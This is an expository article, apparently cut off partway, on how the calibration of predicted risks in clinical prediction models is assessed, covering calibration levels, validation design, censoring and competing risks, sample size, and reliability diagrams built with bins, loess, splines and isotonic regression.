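# Calibration of predicted probabilities in clinical prediction models: how it is assessed, and which machine-learning tools carry over to medical data

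## What it means for a predicted risk to be right

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses what a doctor knows about a patient, such as age, a blood test result or the size of a lesion on a scan, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will later have some event. Existing models estimate the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant, that a patient will die soon after heart surgery, or that IVF treatment will end in a live birth. Some are regression equations with half a dozen terms and some are neural networks, but they all output a single number between 0 and 1 for each patient, called the predicted risk.

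Doctors and patients act on predicted risks, so it matters whether the predictions are right. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues argued in *Calibration* (2019) that an IVF model that badly overstates the chance of a live birth gives couples false hope, even if it distinguishes well between couples with good and poor prospects. Such a model lacks calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur.

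### One patient proves nothing

Suppose a model gives a woman with an ovarian tumor a 20% risk of cancer, and the tumor proves malignant. This outcome alone can't show whether the predicted risk was right, because a 20% risk is compatible with either a malignant or a benign tumor. The UK Met Office used to tell the public that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, and that the test is what happens over "a long run of days" with the same forecast. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of machine-learning methods by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, quotes the passage. In medicine, the same test uses a group of patients instead of a run of days. If the model gave 200 patients a 20% risk, about 40 of them should have the event.

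*On Individual Risk* (2014), by the statistician Philip Dawid, is a critique of the idea that each person has a true risk that a better model would find. The example is Sam, whose risk of dying in the next 12 months somebody wants to know. One can look up the death rate among men of Sam's age who smoke as he does. Matching on diet and exercise as well gives a different rate, because it comes from a different group. The rates may not settle down as finer matching shrinks the group, eventually to Sam alone. This is the reference class problem: a person belongs to many groups, each with its own rate.

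Doctors run into the problem whenever two sound models disagree about a patient. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviewed such disagreements and argued that they arise because patients have no unique risk for either model to get right, an explanation it found missing from the medical literature. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), by Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, made it clearer how large the disagreements can be. The team trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, varying the algorithm, the treatment of missing values, the definition of tumor size, the hospital that supplied the training patients and the random sample drawn. They then applied every model to the same 100 women.

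On average, the models separated malignant from benign tumors very well. But even when each model was trained on 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, and for one woman they spanned 99. When surgery was recommended at a risk of 10% or more, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether to recommend it, only slightly less than the 12% with 400 training patients. The large training sets were synthetic, and cancer was common among these patients (37%), which widens the ranges. However, all the models used the same six predictors, and letting those vary would probably have increased the spread.

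*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that a group's rate does not by itself justify assigning the same probability to each member. If a woman belongs to a group in which 20% have cancer, it takes further argument to put her own probability at 20%. Dawid takes a practical approach, judging forecasts against outcomes and leaving open whether true individual probabilities exist. Calibration can be checked this way, provided the check is on groups.

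### Ranking patients and getting the number right

The worked examples from here on use 1,000 invented patients. A model has given each patient one of five predicted risks.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Events predicted | Events observed | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 12 | 3% |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 18 | 6% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 24 | 12% |
| 40% | 80 | 32 | 24 | 30% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 12 | 60% |
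| All (mean 13.6%) | 1,000 | 136 | 90 | 9% |

The model appears to rank patients well by risk. The event rate in the last column rises at every step, from 3% among the patients with the lowest predicted risk to 60% among those with the highest. But the predicted risk is higher than the event rate in every row, and the model predicted 136 events in total when 90 occurred.

The invented model is good at discrimination, which means giving higher risks to patients who have the event than to patients who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. This model's AUROC is 0.76.

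The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, not their size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk of malignancy in women with an ovarian tumor. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery. For the invented patients, the same change lowers the 70% group to 0.7%. The AUROC is still 0.76, but the model now predicts between one and two events where 90 occurred.

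A model can also be well calibrated on average but discriminate poorly. If it predicts a 9% risk for all 1,000 patients, its predictions match the 9% event rate exactly, but its AUROC falls to 0.5 and doctors can't use it to tell which patients are at higher risk.

Real models can also rank patients well while predicting inaccurate risks, though less extremely. In 894 new women, ADNEX had an excellent AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. NICE Framingham, a cardiovascular risk model, overestimated risk in British patients but ranked them marginally better than its competitor QRISK2, which was well calibrated. Researchers who report only the AUROC will miss these errors, and systematic reviews cited by Van Calster and colleagues in 2019 found that studies assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

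### Four levels of calibration

Agreement between predicted risks and event rates can mean several things, depending on how finely the patients are divided. In 2016, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues sorted these meanings into four increasingly strict levels in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*. A model that meets one level also meets all the levels below it.

**Mean calibration** holds when the average predicted risk equals the overall event rate. The invented model fails at this level because its average predicted risk is 13.6% and the event rate is 9%. Mean calibration is a weak requirement, since errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 1% for each of 100 patients and 39% for each of another 100, and 10 patients in the first group and 30 in the second have the event. The model predicted 40 events and 40 occurred, so mean calibration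 holds, even though the predicted risks in both groups are badly off.

**Weak calibration** adds a condition on the spread of the risks. The check is a logistic regression of the outcome on the logit of the predicted risk (the logarithm of its odds):

logit(probability of the event) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

Weak calibration requires a slope b of 1, and an intercept a of 0 when b is held at 1. The patients at 1% and 39% give a slope of about 0.33 because their predicted risks lie much further apart than their event rates. If 100 patients at each predicted risk of 20%, 50% and 80% have 25, 40 and 85 events respectively, the slope is exactly 1 and the intercept exactly 0. Weak calibration therefore holds, even though only 40 of the 100 patients at 50% had the event. This level is called weak partly because two parameters cannot capture a curve that bends, and partly because an ordinary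 logistic regression model reaches it automatically on the data used to build it.

**Moderate calibration** is what most people have in mind when they use the word without a qualifier. Among patients with a predicted risk of 25%, 1 in 4 should have the disease, and likewise for every other value:

P(event | predicted risk = p) = p

Machine-learning researchers use the same equation to define a calibrated two-class classifier. In the table, the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 20% had 24 events rather than the expected 40. If the model had assigned risks of 3%, 6%, 12%, 30% and 60% to the five groups, it would have been moderately calibrated in these patients.

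**Strong calibration** requires the predicted risk to match the event rate for every combination of predictor values. Suppose the corrected model predicts a 12% risk for 200 patients, of whom 100 are young with a worrying blood test and 100 are old with a reassuring one. If 4 of the young patients and 20 of the old ones have the event, 12% is correct for the whole group but too high for the young patients (4%) and too low for the old ones (20%). Strong calibration depends only on the predictors in the model, so a model that does not use smoking can meet this standard even if smokers and non-smokers with the same age and blood test have different event rates.

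A patient would naturally want strong calibration, but hardly anyone aims for it because its requirements are so hard to meet. Van Calster and colleagues call it "utopia". The equation would need the correct form, including every nonlinear effect and every interaction between predictors. Its coefficients would also have to be free of the overfitting that comes with finite samples and pushes predicted risks toward the extremes. Measurement error is another obstacle, particularly when it differs between hospitals.

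Nor could anybody confirm that a model's predicted risks were right for every combination of predictor values. One simulation used four predictors with three values each, which makes 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, whose event rate can only be 0 or 1. Even when the model was built on 10,000 patients and tested on another 10,000, predicted risks and observed event rates still differed. Agreement was near perfect only with 10 million patients in each set. A continuous predictor such as age makes confirmation harder, since there may be as many combinations as patients, and each observed event rate is then 0 or 1.

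A strongly calibrated model can support better decisions than a moderately calibrated one, but moderate calibration still provides a proven guarantee that weak calibration does not. Acting on a moderately calibrated model is, on average, no worse than treating everybody or treating nobody, when the harm of unnecessary treatment is weighed against the benefit of necessary treatment.

No real dataset will show exact equality at any level, so researchers have to decide how close is close enough. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study, required the mean to be within 1 percentage point, the slope and intercept to be within 0.1 of their targets, and, for moderate calibration, the average gap to be at most 1.5 points. Approximate strong calibration also required that no more than a tenth of patients have a gap above 3 points.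 For an event with a 3% rate, the study multiplied the limits on the probability scale by 0.3, because small absolute gaps are easy to achieve when all the risks are small. The limits are conventions, so the study repeated its analysis with all of them halved and doubled. It could also compare predictions with the true risk, which is known only in a simulation.

### Two traditions

The practice of checking probabilities against outcomes began in weather forecasting. In 1920 the American meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published a table of 123 rain forecasts grouped by their stated probability. It had rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state probabilities they didn't believe, and in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) he proposed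 what is now called the Brier score. The national weather service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, which, as *Probability forecasting in meteorology* notes, gave the field very large sets of forecasts to evaluate. Meteorologists plotted the observed frequency against the forecast probability and called the plot a reliability diagram. Machine-learning researchers adopted these tools for classifiers and added methods for correcting the probabilities. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan recount in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) that interest surged after researchers found that modern neural networks, unlike those of a decade earlier, were poorly calibrated.

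In 1958 David Cox proposed the logistic regression of outcomes on predictions that now yields the calibration slope. According to Stevens and Poppe, in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, Cox's paper described the slope as a measure of "spread" and did not use the word calibration. They also show that a slope of 1 can accompany bad calibration. Medical statisticians based a method for correcting models, logistic recalibration, on the same regression. Their standard test became external validation, in which a finished model is tested on patients from another place or period. In one example, researchers in Innsbruck took a model of coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centers and tested it on 4,888 of their own patients. The intercept of −1.04 and slope of 0.63 showed that the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme.

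Medical and machine-learning researchers sometimes use different names for the same or similar methods. The calibration plot used in medicine is the same as the reliability diagram used in machine learning, and logistic recalibration closely resembles machine learning's Platt scaling. Medical papers now often use measures from both fields, which do not always rank models in the same order. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compared four models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. The hierarchical model ranked second on the Brier score but last on the expected calibration error, a machine-learning measure that averages the gaps between predicted and observed rates. Its calibration slope of 2.69 was also the furthest from 1.

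A weather service gets a new outcome every day, and the developer of an image classifier may have many thousands of labeled test cases. A hospital may have only a few dozen events, in patients unlike those the model was trained on, and a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. Each step of a calibration check therefore requires deciding which tools made for forecasts and classifiers still work under those conditions.

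## Choosing the patients, the outcome and the sample size for the check

Before plotting anything, researchers choose the patients to test the model on, decide what counts as an event and by when, and work out how many patients they need. A poor choice can make a poorly calibrated model look well calibrated, or the reverse, and the plots and summary numbers may not reveal the problem.

### Testing on old patients and on new ones

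The patients who supplied a model's development data are the easiest to test it on but the least informative. An ordinary logistic regression model is automatically weakly calibrated in those patients, with a calibration slope of 1, even if every predictor is a random number.

Discrimination also looks too good in the development data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, drew samples of 200 to 10,000 from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. In each sample they built a model to predict early death from four real predictors and ten that were noise. In the smallest samples, the AUROC measured on the same patients ranged from 0.7 to almost 1. A model built on the whole trial had an AUROC of 0.815.

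Internal validation uses the development data to estimate how a model would perform in new patients from the same population. Many researchers do this by randomly setting aside 30% of the patients for testing, which Collins and colleagues advise against. With 200 patients, this leaves 140 to build the model and 60 to test it, too few for either, and researchers who dislike the result can split the data again. Cross-validation wastes less data. Researchers divide the patients into five or ten groups, build a model on all but one group, test it on the group left out, and repeat until they have tested on every group.

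Bootstrapping also uses every patient both to develop the model and to check it. To correct the calibration slope, researchers draw a sample of the same size from the development patients with replacement, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. They repeat the entire model-building procedure on that sample, including any selection of predictors. The new model has a slope of 1 in its own sample but perhaps only 0.85 in the original patients. The difference, 0.15, is called optimism. The researchers repeat this about 500 times and subtract the average optimism from the original model's slope of 1. If the corrected slope is 0.85, the model has overfitted and its predictions will probably be too extreme for new patients of the same kind. The researchers can multiply its coefficients by 0.85 to compensate.

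Neither method is a useful test of mean calibration. The patients left out of each round come from the same hospitals and years as the rest, so their event rate will differ from the average predicted risk only by chance. Van Calster and colleagues call mean calibration irrelevant at internal validation for this reason, and recommend checking the calibration slope.

A model's average predicted risk often differs from the event rate in a new place. The ISARIC 4C Deterioration model predicts whether an adult admitted to hospital with COVID-19 will need ventilation or critical care, or die. Its developers set London aside and ran an internal-external cross-validation on eight other British regions, building the model on seven and testing it on the eighth, in rotation. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues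 (2026) used those results to estimate how well the model would be calibrated in a new region. The calibration slope would very probably lie between 0.95 and 1.04, but the event rate could be anywhere from 25 percentage points below the average predicted risk to 24 points above it. The model did well in London, with a calibration intercept of 0, but the results from the other regions gave no assurance of that.

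A model can also predict the total number of events accurately and still have a poor calibration slope. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) took a model of death after a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients with only 135 deaths, and tested it on the other 38,642 patients in the same trial. The ratio of observed to expected events (O/E), where the expected number is the sum of the predicted risks, was 1.01, which is almost perfect. The slope was 0.72, as expected from a model overfitted to a small sample.

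An external validation only shows how a model performs in patients like those it includes. UK Biobank, a popular research database, recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a good result there doesn't show how a model performs in 80-year-olds. The predictors also have to be available when doctors use the model. A model meant for use before surgery, for example, can't rely on blood loss during the operation.

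Some journals refuse to publish a new model without an external validation. Collins and colleagues think this pushes researchers to test on whatever data are at hand, and that a large, representative development dataset with a sound internal validation may be enough at first. That is reasonable for patients the dataset represents, but the COVID-19 results show that internal validation gives little assurance that predicted risks will match the average risk elsewhere.

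### What counts as an event

The observed event rate is the rate of recorded events, which depends on how the outcome is defined. The COVID-19 model counts admission to critical care as an event, so a hospital with few critical-care beds may record fewer events among equally sick patients. The model would then seem to overestimate risk there. Riley and colleagues recommend a standard checklist whose questions include whether the outcome was defined in the same way for everyone and whether the people who determined it were unaware of the predictors. If a doctor uses a blood test to diagnose a disease, a model that includes the test will agree with the diagnosis partly because both use the same result.

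The predictions and the observed outcomes also need to cover the same length of time. Suppose the model predicted 136 events within one year among the 1,000 invented patients, and 90 occurred. If the risk stayed the same in the second year, about 172 patients would have had the event by the end of that year. Researchers who compared the one-year predictions with two-year outcomes would get an O/E ratio of 1.26 and conclude that the model underestimates risk, when it overestimates it.

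Errors in the records have a simple effect on the event rate:

recorded rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true event rate, s is the share of true events that are recorded, and f is the share of event-free patients wrongly recorded as having the event. If one event in five goes unrecorded, the invented patients have 72 recorded events rather than 90, and the O/E ratio falls from 0.66 to 0.53.

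Falsely recorded events distort calibration most where risks are low, because nearly everyone there is event-free. Of the 400 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, 12 had the event. If the records wrongly list 2% of the other 388 as having it, that adds about 8 events, for a total of 20. The recorded event rate is then 5%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated in its largest group. Among the 20 patients with a predicted risk of 70%, the same error rate adds less than a fifth of an event.

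### When follow-up ends early

Many models predict an event within a fixed period, and some patients' records stop before the period ends because they moved away or the study closed. Statisticians call these patients censored. Dropping them because their final outcome is unknown biases the event rate.

Suppose the table shows events within two years. Of the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 24 had the event, 12 in each year. Now suppose the study closed early, so that half of the 188 patients who were event-free after one year had no second year of follow-up. The researchers would see the 12 events in the first year and about 6 in the second, among the 94 patients still in the study.

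Counting the 94 censored patients as event-free gives an event rate of 18/200, or 9%, which is too low. Dropping them gives 18/106, or 17%, which is too high, because it removes only people who got through the first year without an event and keeps everyone who had one. Dropping them would also make the model look better calibrated than it is, because 17% is closer to the predicted 20% than the true rate of 12% is.

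The Kaplan–Meier estimator includes each patient for as long as their record lasts. In the first year, 188 of 200 patients avoided the event (94%). In the second, 88 of the 94 still being followed did (93.6%). Multiplying the two proportions gives an 88% chance of avoiding the event for two years, or a risk of 12%, which is correct. In practice, software updates the calculation at every event instead of once a year. The method assumes that censored patients had the same later risk as those who stayed. That is plausible when a study closes on a fixed date, but not when patients stop attending because they are getting sicker.

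Kaplan–Meier gives one rate for a group, whereas a smooth calibration curve needs a value for every patient. Pseudo-values supply one. The researchers estimate the risk F from all n patients, then estimate it again without patient i, and compute

pseudo-value for patient i = n × F − (n − 1) × F without i

With complete follow-up, this gives exactly 1 for a patient with the event and 0 for a patient without it. In the example, a patient censored after one year gets 0.064, the second-year risk among patients still followed (6/94). A patient with an event in the second year gets about 1.95, because that patient also represents another whose second year is missing. The individual values look odd, but they average 12%, and researchers can smooth them against the predicted risks as they would ordinary outcomes.

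### Deaths from other causes

A patient who dies of a stroke can no longer develop kidney failure, so death differs from other reasons for a record to end, and statisticians call it a competing event. If, among the same 200 patients, the 94 who disappeared after the first year had instead died of other causes, only 18 of the 200 would ever have the event, and the correct rate would be 9%. If the researchers treated those deaths as censoring, Kaplan–Meier would still give 12%, which is the risk if nobody could die of other causes.

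The cumulative incidence function, also called the Aalen–Johansen estimator, gives the real-world risk. The first year contributes 12/200, or 6%. Only 94 of the 200 patients (47%) enter the second year alive and event-free, and 6.4% of them have the event, which adds 3 percentage points and brings the total to 9%.

The difference can reverse the conclusion about a widely recommended model. In *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation* (2021), Ramspek, Teece and colleagues tested the Kidney Failure Risk Equation on 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. Within five years, 2,764 had started dialysis or received a transplant, and 3,357 had died first. Another 6,410 had joined the registry too recently for five years of follow-up. Counting these patients as event-free would give a kidney failure rate of 20%, and excluding them would give 39%.

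Kaplan–Meier overestimated the observed five-year risk of kidney failure, which made the predictions look excellent. Its estimates for kidney failure, for death and for remaining free of both added up to 120%, although every patient falls into exactly one of these groups. With the cumulative incidence function, the observed risk was about 31%, almost 10 points below the average prediction (O/E ratio 0.76). In the tenth of patients at highest risk, the model predicted a risk of 81%, but 58% had kidney failure. At two years, when fewer patients had died, the O/E ratio was 0.94, much closer to 1.

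The equation's developers had treated deaths as censoring, so a validation with Kaplan–Meier repeated the error and couldn't detect it. A clinic planning dialysis needs to know how many patients will actually require it. The equation arguably gives the correct risk for patients who do not die first, which Ramspek and colleagues accept is occasionally what someone wants to know. *Using the kidney failure risk equation to predict end-stage kidney disease*, a later validation in patients of South Asian ethnicity, used both estimators.

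Pseudo-values also work with competing events if F is the cumulative incidence. In *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)*, Austin, Putter and colleagues (2022) instead proposed fitting a Fine–Gray model, which is a regression model for cumulative incidence, with the predicted risk as the only predictor and a flexible curve linking the two. The fitted model estimates the observed risk at each predicted risk. This method performed well in their simulations, but its estimates of observed risk depend on the assumptions of this second model.

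### How many patients are enough

The invented model predicted 136 events and 90 occurred, so its O/E ratio is 90/136 = 0.66. Another 1,000 patients from the same population would not produce exactly 90 events. If patients' outcomes are independent, the variance of the number of events is roughly N × p × (1 − p), where N is the number of patients and p the event rate. Dividing by the square of the expected count, N × p, gives the variance of its logarithm, and therefore

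standard error of log(O/E) ≈ √((1 − p) / (N × p)) = √(0.91/90) ≈ 0.10

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of log(0.66) and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.81. The whole interval is below 1, so 1,000 patients are enough to show that the model overestimates risk, but the true figure could be anywhere from 74 to 110 events for every 136 predicted. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about 4,000 patients and would narrow the interval to 0.60 to 0.73. Patients treated in the same hospital tend to resemble one another, which makes the real uncertainty larger than these intervals reflect.

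The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of events. If only 1% of 1,000 patients have the event, there are 10 events and the standard error is 0.31. The interval then runs from about half the estimated ratio to almost twice it. For a rare disease, 1,000 test cases can therefore be a tiny sample, though a machine-learning researcher would not usually consider it one.

A calibration curve needs more data than a single ratio does. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies of the COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, in which the model's predictions were exactly right. Even so, for patients with predicted risks below 5%, the observed risks on the curves ranged from 0% to 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, they ranged from 60% to 100%.

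Researchers long relied on rules of thumb to avoid this. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. For a calibration curve, the usual suggestion became 200 patients with the event and 200 without. Van Calster and colleagues repeated this suggestion in 2019 and called for more research on how the event rate affects it. At the invented patients' event rate of 9%, 200 events require about 2,200 patients.

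These rules do not account for how widely the predicted risks are spread, which strongly affects the precision of the estimated slope. Riley and colleagues therefore base the sample size on the precision that researchers want. Researchers state the event rate, AUROC and distribution of predicted risks they expect, and usually assume that the model is well calibrated. They choose a maximum width for the 95% interval of each measure, calculate the sample size each one needs, and take the largest. For the COVID-19 model, with an event rate of 43%, an interval of width 0.22 for the O/E ratio required 423 patients. A width of 0.3 for the slope required 949 patients with 408 events, about twice the rule of thumb.

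For the invented patients, meeting the same target for the slope would take about 1,750 patients if their predicted risks were correct. Meeting the target for the O/E ratio would take about 3,200 at an event rate of 9%. But the targets may need to change with the event rate. An 11% error in the ratio amounts to about 5 percentage points when 43% of patients have the event and only 1 point when 9% do, so researchers might accept a wider interval at the lower rate.

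There is no formula for how wide a confidence interval can acceptably be. Riley and colleagues suggest simulating calibration curves at the proposed sample size and checking how much they vary. With 949 COVID-19 patients, the curves spread over 5 to 15 percentage points in most places. Narrowing the confidence interval for the calibration slope to a width of 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and reduce the spread only to 5 to 10 points, which hardly seems worth the extra patients. With 100 events, the spread was 20 to 25 points. When follow-up is incomplete, researchers have to calculate the sample size itself by simulation, because there is no simple formula.

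Such a calculation can also make a small study look large enough. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, used Riley's software to calculate a minimum of 330 patients and 33 events. The study had 443 patients and 43 events, which met this minimum, but by the formula above, the 95% interval for its O/E ratio would still run from about 25% below the estimate to 33% above it.

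The calculations also rely on guesses about the model's performance without allowing for their uncertainty, and the resulting sample size gives the desired precision only on average. Sadatsafavi and colleagues replaced the guesses with probability distributions and required a 90% chance that the interval would be narrow enough. In their version of the COVID-19 example, this raised the requirement for the O/E ratio from 425 patients to 522 and for the slope from 1,056 to 1,181. They recommended stopping at 522, because more patients would do little to improve the choice between using the model, treating everyone and treating no one. That argument is persuasive if doctors use the model only to decide on treatment, but weaker if they tell patients their predicted risks, because the risks themselves then have to be accurate.

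All these intervals treat the model as fixed, although a different development sample would have produced a different model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, added that uncertainty. They built a model on 1,231 heart attack patients from one region and tested it on 1,717 from another, of whom 95 died. The O/E ratio was 0.76, with a conventional interval of 0.63 to 0.92. Allowing for chance differences between development samples widened the interval to 0.57 to 1.02. More than half of the variance behind this wider interval came from the development sample, so testing the model on more patients would have narrowed it only slightly. A hospital about to use this exact model needs the conventional interval, because the coefficients are fixed. The wider interval matters to a guideline committee that expects the developers to refit the model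 every few years.

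## Drawing the reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed event rate on the vertical axis. The diagonal marks perfect calibration. The model overestimates risk where points fall below the diagonal and underestimates it where they fall above.

The table of 1,000 invented patients gives five points, with predicted risks and event rates of 5% and 3%, 10% and 6%, 20% and 12%, 40% and 30%, and 70% and 60%. All five lie below the diagonal, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points on the left to 10 on the right. Three of them, representing 900 patients, are in the leftmost fifth of the plot, where a gap of 2 percentage points is hard to see even though the predicted risk is 1.7 times the event rate.

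This plot was easy to draw because the model gives only five different risks. Most models give nearly every patient a different one. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains, each predicted risk then belongs to a single patient, whose observed rate is 0 or 1. To estimate a rate in between, researchers have to group patients with similar predicted risks, and the diagram depends on how they group them.

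### Bins

The oldest method sorts patients into bins and plots one point per bin. Equal-width bins divide the probability scale at fixed intervals, such as every 10 percentage points. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of patients, and medical papers typically use five or ten of these bins.

Equal-width bins work badly when most risks are low. Of the invented patients, 700 have a predicted risk of 10% or less. With ten equal-width bins, they all fall in the first bin and are plotted as a single point, with an average predicted risk of 7.1% and an event rate of 4.3%. Three other bins hold 200, 80 and 20 patients, and six are empty. Some researchers plot each point at the middle of its bin. The first point would then be at a predicted risk of 5% and an event rate of 4.3%, almost on the diagonal, although the model predicted 50 events among these patients and 30 occurred. *A comprehensive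 review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends plotting each point at the bin's average predicted risk instead.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a wide bin, just as they can in the overall average. If 32 of the 400 patients with a predicted risk of 5% had the event (8%) and 18 of the 300 with a predicted risk of 10% did (6%), the bin would contain 50 predicted and 50 observed events, so its point would lie exactly on the diagonal.

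Ten equal-count bins of 100 patients each divide the low-risk patients more finely, but the last bin combines the 80 patients with a predicted risk of 40% with the 20 at 70%. The resulting point, with a mean predicted risk of 46% and an observed rate of 36%, shows little about either group. Each of the first four bins contains only patients with a predicted risk of 5% and would have about 3 events. By chance alone, that number could easily range from 0 to 6, so the points scatter.

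In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) describe the choice of bin width as an unavoidable trade-off, because wider bins average away more noise but also more real variation. They add that the choice is fairly arbitrary and lets an analyst fudge the results, deliberately or not.

Dimitriadis and colleagues showed how much the choice of bins can matter. They drew the reliability diagram for 86 daily forecasts of the probability of rain in Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams looked very different. The one with 10 bins had a sharp upward spike at a forecast of about 25%, which a reader could easily have taken for a defect in the forecasts. Its bins held fewer than nine forecasts each on average, and with so few, moving a boundary slightly can change a bin's observed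 rate of rain a lot.

The number of bins should grow with the sample, because with a fixed number the estimates generally stay biased however large the sample is. In theory, the number of equal-count bins should be proportional to the cube root of the sample size. Using the cube root itself gives about 5 bins for 100 patients, 10 for 1,000 and 22 for 10,000. The customary ten bins are therefore reasonable for a medium-sized study but too coarse for a very large one.

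### Smooth curves

Medical statisticians often draw a smooth curve instead. CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistical language R, uses a method called loess by default. To estimate the event rate at a predicted risk of 20%, loess takes the patients whose predicted risks are closest to 20%, fits a line or a gentle curve to their outcomes, and reads off its height at 20%. It then repeats this at other predicted risks. As *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes, nearer patients count for more. The usual formula is

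weight = (1 − (d/h)³)³

where d is the patient's distance from 20% and h is the distance to the edge of the window. A patient halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.67, and one at the edge has a weight of 0.

The main setting is the span, the share of all patients in each window. Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, found that R's default of 0.75 worked well. However, a window with this span is very wide where patients are scarce. For the invented patients, the window around 70% reaches down to 5%, and the 20 patients with a predicted risk of 70% supply only 18% of the total weight. A straight-line fit there gives an event rate of 59%, close to the observed 60%. If 8 of those 20 patients had had the event instead of 12, the estimate at this end of the curve would have been 15 percentage points lower, at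 44%.

Austin and Steyerberg saw the same instability with correctly specified models when they simulated samples of 500 to 10,000 patients and drew 50 loess curves for each setting. When 10% or more of patients had the event, the curves barely differed across the range of predicted risks where most patients lay, but spread out at the highest risks. With an event rate of 1% and 500 or 1,000 patients (only 5 or 10 events), calibration was hard to judge. They also compared loess with ten equal-count groups in 500 simulated datasets per setting. Both methods gave the same results on average, but the grouped results varied more between datasets.

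In another simulation, Austin and Steyerberg left out a predictor that changed the effect of the one they kept. On average, the loess curve showed no miscalibration, even with 10,000 patients, although in the most extreme case the model's AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the correct model. The model lacked strong calibration, but a reliability diagram of the whole sample can't reveal this because it checks only moderate calibration.

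The main alternative to loess is a restricted cubic spline, a flexible curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. The curve is straight beyond the outermost knots. Researchers usually fit it by logistic regression on the logit of the predicted risk, which keeps the curve between 0% and 100%, whereas loess fits ordinary least-squares lines and can stray outside that range. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) includes in its simulations a spline with four knots and a penalized spline, which uses the data to set its smoothness.

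Software usually places four knots at the 5th, 35th, 65th and 95th percentiles of predicted risk. For the invented patients, these percentiles are predicted risks of 5%, 5%, 10% and 40%, so the curve is a straight line above 40% on the logit scale. This makes its right-hand end steadier than a loess curve's, but only because the method assumes a straight line where there are few patients to test that assumption.

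### A curve that can only rise

Isotonic regression instead assumes that the event rate never falls as the predicted risk rises. Among all curves that satisfy this assumption, it finds the one closest to the outcomes in squared distance. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this curve by going through the patients from lowest to highest predicted risk and merging neighbors whenever the event rate falls. The table shows the steps for eight patients.

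| Predicted risk | 4% | 8% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (1 = event) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After three patients | 0% | 50% | 50% | | | | | |
| After five patients | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | | |
| Adding the sixth | 0% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% | | |
| Merging backward | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | | |
| Final curve | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

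The patient at 8% had the event and the patient at 12% did not, so the rate falls from 100% to 0%. The algorithm merges the two into a block with a rate of 50%. The patients at 20% and 30% form another block at 50%, which can stay separate because its rate is no lower than the first block's. The patient at 45% had no event and joins the second block, lowering its rate to one in three. This is below the first block's 50%, so the algorithm merges the two blocks into one with two events among five patients, a rate of 40%. The last two patients both had the event, so no further merging is needed.

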